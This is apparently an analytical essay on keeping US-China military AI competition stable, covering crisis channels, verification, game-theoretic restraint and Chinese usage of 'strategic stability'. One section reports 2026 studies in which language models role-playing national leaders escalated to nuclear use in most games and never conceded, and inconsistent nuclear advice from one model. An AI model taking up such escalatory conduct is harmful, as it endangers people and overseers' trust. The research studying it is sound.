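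Such measures are attractive partly because treaties have become hard to reach. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other nuclear or AI agreements. An American president can also adopt non-binding measures without Congress, according to Lawfare, but for the same reason the next president can easily drop them.

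Lonergan looks for comparison to the measures that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted during the Cold War, though she expects today's politics and the nature of AI to create new difficulties and opportunities. The first was the hotline set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships and to meet every year to review incidents. Those meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

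The US-Soviet naval agreement worked partly because each navy followed the other around the world, so both had something to gain from restraint. Most encounters between American and Chinese forces take place near China, so Beijing sees less to gain from mutual restraint. That could change as Chinese ships sail more often near Alaska and Guam. AI also makes cause and intent harder to judge, because the owner of a malfunctioning drone may not know why it turned towards a ship, whereas a Soviet captain knew why he had.

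The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, puts more weight on practice than on the wording of an agreement. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. The institute's CATALINK project also aims to build a communications system that can withstand a crisis. Cold War practice supports the advice to talk regularly, because American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, often by sending each other passages of literature. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* likewise recommends regular non-emergency messages.

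Godek and Elmgren would go further and give the dialogue four tasks: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting notification procedures and reviewing incidents. They would adapt existing defence channels for military AI that operates in the physical world. That seems sensible, because defence officials can locate a drone much faster than a finance ministry can.

### A stray drone at two in the morning

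Suppose an unarmed American surveillance drone flying 90 kilometres from the Chinese coast stops obeying commands and turns towards land at 400 kilometres an hour. Chinese airspace begins about 22 kilometres from the coast, so the drone will enter it in roughly ten minutes. A useful message would have to reach a Chinese air-defence officer before then.

| What to include | In this case | How it helps |
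|---|---|---|
| Identity | One unarmed drone, with its position, height and transponder code | Radar operators can find it and check the message |
| Known facts | It stopped obeying commands at 2:04 am | The facts stay true if the explanation changes |
| Suspected cause | A navigation software fault, though jamming is possible | The sender does not claim more than it knows |
| Likely next move | It will fly straight until its fuel runs out in three hours | China can plan a response |
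| The sender's actions | Other drones are returning to base, and no aircraft will follow this one | The flight looks less like the start of an attack |
| Permitted response | China may shoot it down, and Washington will not retaliate | Neither side has to guess what the other will tolerate |
| Contact | A named duty officer, with an update in five minutes | Someone can answer questions |

The message leaves out details about the drone's software, the quality of its cameras and the purpose of its flight. Chinese officers don't need these details to decide what to do, and American officers would refuse to share them.

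The Chinese side may still suspect a trick, since a false report of a malfunction would be a good way to test its air defences. Radar can confirm the drone's course and the return of the others, but the Chinese side could still misread these movements. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A sudden withdrawal of drones could also look like preparation for combat, so the message has to explain the withdrawal.

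The Americans would also have to decide which channel to use. Logogram would reserve the AI channel for shared risks such as malfunctions, and use other channels for clearly hostile acts by a state. But at 2:05 am nobody knows whether the drone has a software fault or China has jammed it. The two governments would do better to choose the channel based on what has happened, in this case a drone out of control, and argue about the cause later.

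A malfunctioning Chinese drone heading for an American destroyer would be a harder test of the channel. The PLA duty officer would have to admit the failure to a foreign military within minutes, and PLA officers often hesitate to report failures even to their own superiors. Advance permission to send a standard message would help. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts from both countries want their governments to prepare for cases in which leaders have only minutes to decide whether they are under attack.

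The two militaries could test the line by sending each other practice alerts at random hours and timing the replies. If the PLA usually answered within three minutes, an American commander could rely on the line while the drone was still in the air. A six-hour reply would come after the drone had crashed or been shot down.

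## What keeps a military AI rivalry stable

A quick reply on a crisis line helps only if the commander who asked thinks it is safe to wait for it. A commander who believes an attack is coming and whoever fires first will win may fire before the reply arrives. Theories of stability try to explain what gives rivals reasons to fire quickly.

In 1958 the American economist Thomas Schelling described how two countries that both want to avoid war can each be tempted to attack for fear that the other will attack first. He later called deterrence more stable the less "accidents, alarms, and mischief" could upset it, according to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019). In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote that the superpowers were to some extent "trapped by our military technology" (quoted in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin, 2026), meaning that the weapons themselves could push the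 two countries into a war neither wanted. The remedy was to make each side's retaliatory forces more secure and, as Schelling (1960) put it, "less in need of striking quickly".

*Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) builds two definitions on this work. Crisis stability means that neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a reason to enlarge or improve its nuclear force out of fear of such an attack in a future crisis. Acton treats both kinds of instability as products of the same fear on different timescales. A frightened government can fire within minutes. It can put its forces on alert within hours, as China's defence minister Lin Biao did in October 1969 when he expected a Soviet attack. It can build more missiles over several years.

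With AI, a frightened government can also field software before its engineers have finished testing it. Competitive stability therefore means that rivals keep competing while neither has a strong reason to strike first or rush unsafe systems into service.

### How military AI adds to the pressure

AI can shorten the time leaders have to think. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, and that a weaker state losing ground might even automate its nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the simulated attack as real,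 because a good training tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Telling the two apart requires someone who can use information from outside the sensors.

Speed also matters in conventional war. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Military Times* investigation which found that the likely cause was old data in the Maven targeting system that still listed the school as a military site and that nobody checked in time.

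Rivals also can't see what each other's AI does. Cautious planners will assume that the other side's drones would fire without human permission, and may build or deploy faster systems to match a capability the other side doesn't have.

The gravest danger, which Qi Haotian described, is that AI could expose a rival's nuclear missiles. Lin warns that AI combined with better sensors might locate even missile submarines, which deter an attack because they are hard to find. AI could also make nuclear war more likely without being part of any nuclear system. If software authorized to attack satellites destroyed some that served both conventional and nuclear forces, the side that lost them might think a nuclear strike was next.

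Fear of falling behind encourages haste. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, many of them by military officers and defence engineers. Few advise caution, and they treat American progress as a reason to catch up. Hu Xiaofeng, one of the writers, said of military AI in 2016, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", though in 2025 he warned *PLA Daily* readers about uncontrolled AI. American policy gives such writers reason to worry. In Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy, the United States vows to dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

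Some uses of AI could make a crisis safer. Lin notes that AI could help resolve conflicting warning signals sooner, giving leaders more time to decide.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Two experiments from 2026 tested how language models behave when they have to advise or act for a nuclear-armed state.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival national leaders in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the model that had made the choice was told it was an accident.

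Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 86 per cent for Claude. GPT-5.2 used them in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of those cases an accident pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

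AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats a widely reported claim that the models reached for nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. That figure is actually the share of games in which both sides sent nuclear signals, which could be as minor as raising an alert.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country and the wording. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, but every model used them in less than 2 per cent.

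The two results differ partly because a small chance of nuclear use on each turn adds up over a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons in more than a quarter of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting, since Payne's models were trying to win a game against an opponent that was also escalating.

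The most relevant result for the PLA, whose units have been trying out tools based on DeepSeek's models, is that DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent model on escalation. It gave the same answer in all five runs on only 25 per cent of prompts, compared with 43 per cent across all models. On 42 per cent of prompts, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

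Neither experiment shows what a real government would do. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Both teams tested general-purpose models rather than military systems, and both worked in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, so results in Chinese could differ too.

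### When restraint pays

A simple model shows what an agreement to go slowly would need in order to last. In each period, the United States and China each choose whether to restrain their military AI or race.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3 for each | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | 1 for each |

If the two governments play only once, both race, because racing gives each a better outcome whatever the other does. If they play indefinitely, racing now can also lose them the future benefits of mutual restraint. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one. A government with d = 0.8 values a gain next period at 80 per cent of the same gain now. Suppose a breach stays hidden for k periods, and both sides race permanently once it comes to light.

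A government that always restrains itself receives 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − d). A government that cheats receives 4 for k periods and 1 in each period after that, which is worth (4 − 3d^k)/(1 − d). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3d^k, which simplifies to d^k ≥ 1/3.

If the other side also imposes a penalty of 1 per period after discovery, perhaps by cutting off the cheater's chip supply, the cheater receives 0 instead of 1 in those periods. The condition then becomes d^k ≥ 1/4. With d = 0.8, permanent restraint is worth 15, and the table shows what cheating is worth.

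| Periods before discovery (k) | d^k | Cheating, no penalty | Cheating, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.410 | 13.9 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 15.1 | 13.4 |
| 6 | 0.262 | 16.1 | 14.8 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 16.9 | 15.8 |

Without a penalty, restraint survives a delay of four periods but not five. The penalty extends that to six.

The threat of a penalty gives leverage here only if the breach is detected. If it is never detected, cheating is worth 20 and the size of the penalty makes no difference. If detection takes ten periods, the penalty would have to be about 6.3 per period, more than twice the payoff from mutual restraint. If it takes four periods or fewer, no penalty would be needed. American officials with a limited budget might therefore do better to spend it on detection than on harsher sanctions.

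Software changes that violate an agreement can stay hidden for a long time. For example, both countries might promise that their drones will hold fire when they lose contact with an operator. A Chinese drone could pass every demonstration and then receive an update that removes the restriction. It would look and fly the same, and the change might not show until an enemy jammed its radio in a war.

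The model leaves out a good deal:

- A lead in AI might be decisive. If racing alone for three periods let one side win for good, later punishment would not deter it.
- The value of the future can drop suddenly. A government that expects war soon might have a d of 0.5, and restraint would then survive a delay of only one period without a penalty.
- Inspectors make mistakes. If honest conduct had a 5 per cent chance per period of looking like a breach, restraint would end by mistake after 20 periods on average.
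- Penalties cost the side that imposes them. China could answer a cut in chip supplies by withholding magnets.
- An armed service might break the promise without its leaders' knowledge.

Even when the condition holds, both sides may race, because a government that expects its rival to race gets a payoff of 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. The model can show when restraint would last but not how the two governments could start it.

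### Which promises can be checked

Lin considers any agreement to limit military AI "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites could detect the Soviet Union building submarines and missile silos, but they can't detect code. On-site inspectors would have to read the code actually running on each computer, and a determined cheat could disguise the code's purpose.

Nuclear inspectors had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a detector for a 1987 missile treaty that told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. AI has no comparable test, and researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

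Recent research has concentrated on chips, which are physical. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites one analysis suggesting that outsiders could detect a secret data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips. Inspectors could check known sites using existing technology, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though visits are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses software that would scan the chips' activity for forbidden research. But a government may suspect that its rival has fooled the monitors. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort, in which states switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from the rival country confirm it, though this would also end the chips' economic benefits.

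These methods suit a limit on training very large models, but they would do little to check the many military systems that need few chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deals with general-purpose AI and treats autonomous weapons as a separate target for agreements.

Lin's conclusion is convincing for limits on what software can do, but it does not apply to every promise about military AI, because some promises concern conduct that the other side can see.

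| Promise | What a rival could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Announce drone-swarm exercises | Whether the exercise matches the notice | How much the drones decided themselves |
| Keep armed drones out of an agreed area | Radar tracks | Who or what was steering |
| Answer practice alerts within three minutes | The time of each reply | Whether officers would answer honestly in a crisis |
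| Test targeting software before use | Test sites and records, if the owner shows them | Whether units use the version that passed |
| Have a person approve each strike | Very little | Whether that person could really refuse |

The promises that are easiest to check matter least for keeping humans in control. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions. But the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce this principle.

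Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight at all. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to demand a short-notice inspection, but that nobody has ever carried one out.

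### Restraint, superiority or sabotage

Mutual restraint is the cheapest way to keep the rivalry stable, if each side can trust the other to comply. Violations are hard to detect, and Gavin's history suggests that limits can also shift an arms race to another area instead of stopping it. After the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile numbers in 1972, both spent heavily on weapons that were more accurate and harder to find. A limit on the number of armed drones could similarly push China and the United States to compete on drone software, where neither can see what the other is doing.

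The same history offers some support to those who prefer American superiority. Washington and Moscow reached an understanding over Europe in 1963, when the United States still had an overwhelming nuclear advantage, and their relations soured after the treaties of the 1970s. But Gavin attributes the understanding to a political bargain in which the United States would keep West Germany from getting its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would stop pressing its demands on West Berlin.

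Superiority can also frighten the weaker side into the behaviour it is meant to prevent. The Chinese articles on military AI treat the American lead as a source of instability that China must correct, and China's nuclear build-up is a similar reaction to American weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the danger to nuclear forces is itself a strong reason not to race. The risk depends largely on the kind of lead. Better tracking of Chinese missiles gives China a reason to fire early, but better protection for American networks does not.

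In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a third possibility, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each great power could sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed about to give the rival a dangerous advantage. Knowing this, none would start such a project. The three say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip factories.

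This threat faces the same problem as the penalty in the model, because a government has to find a project before it can sabotage it. It might find a huge data centre, but not the small computers that run most military software. The two sides would also need to agree on which projects are intolerable, or one could attack what the other regards as ordinary research. A missile that hits a data centre could look like the start of a war. Tampering is quieter, but if American hackers secretly corrupted a Chinese model and the PLA later used it to choose targets, the tampering would have made Chinese weapons less safe.

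Neither superiority nor sabotage gives the PLA a reason to test its drones more carefully. More careful testing would still require some form of restraint that Beijing accepts.

### What Beijing means by strategic stability

Chinese officials now use "strategic stability" to mean something much broader than Schelling's idea. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". People's Daily's *China and the U.S. advance the constructive bilateral relationship of strategic stability* (2026) lists its four parts, none of which mentions missiles or first strikes: cooperation comes first, competition stays within limits, the two sides manage their differences, and they can expect peace.

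The Communist Party's newspaper also rejects defining the relationship as "strategic competition" and calls Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries. An American negotiator might therefore arrive to discuss warning systems and find that the Chinese side wants to discuss arms sales to Taiwan. *Strategic stability, a new framework for China-U.S. relations*, a Xinhua column (Benhami, 2026), interprets "strategic stability" more mildly, as managing competition and keeping channels open during tense periods.

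This wording marks a change from 2013, when Acton reported that much Chinese writing described the classic concept as unsuitable for relations with the United States because it assumed a balance between the two sides that did not exist. Beijing may now be more comfortable with the phrase because it sees China as closer to an equal, though it has also changed what the phrase means.

The two governments have disagreed about the terms. Washington added that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". In July Beijing Review's *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (2026) objected that these words would let Americans turn strategic stability into a series of trade demands. It also admitted that the Chinese interpretation would require the United States to show restraint on Taiwan, technology and alliances, which would go against its current policies. By November Xi had adopted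 the American words and added "respect". Xinhua reported him saying in Shenzhen that the relationship rested on "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

Beijing's broad definition has some merit. Gavin also concludes that peace depends more on political understandings than on limits to technology. But the bargain of 1963 specified what each government had to do about Germany and Berlin, while "competition within proper limits" gives Chinese and American officers no rule for what a drone may do. The broad definition also makes it easier for Beijing to suspend military talks because of disputes over Taiwan, as it did in 2022 and 2024, and to present this as a defence of stability.

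The United States and China agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan. If it covers military AI, negotiators could add promises that each side can check, such as advance notice of drone exercises.
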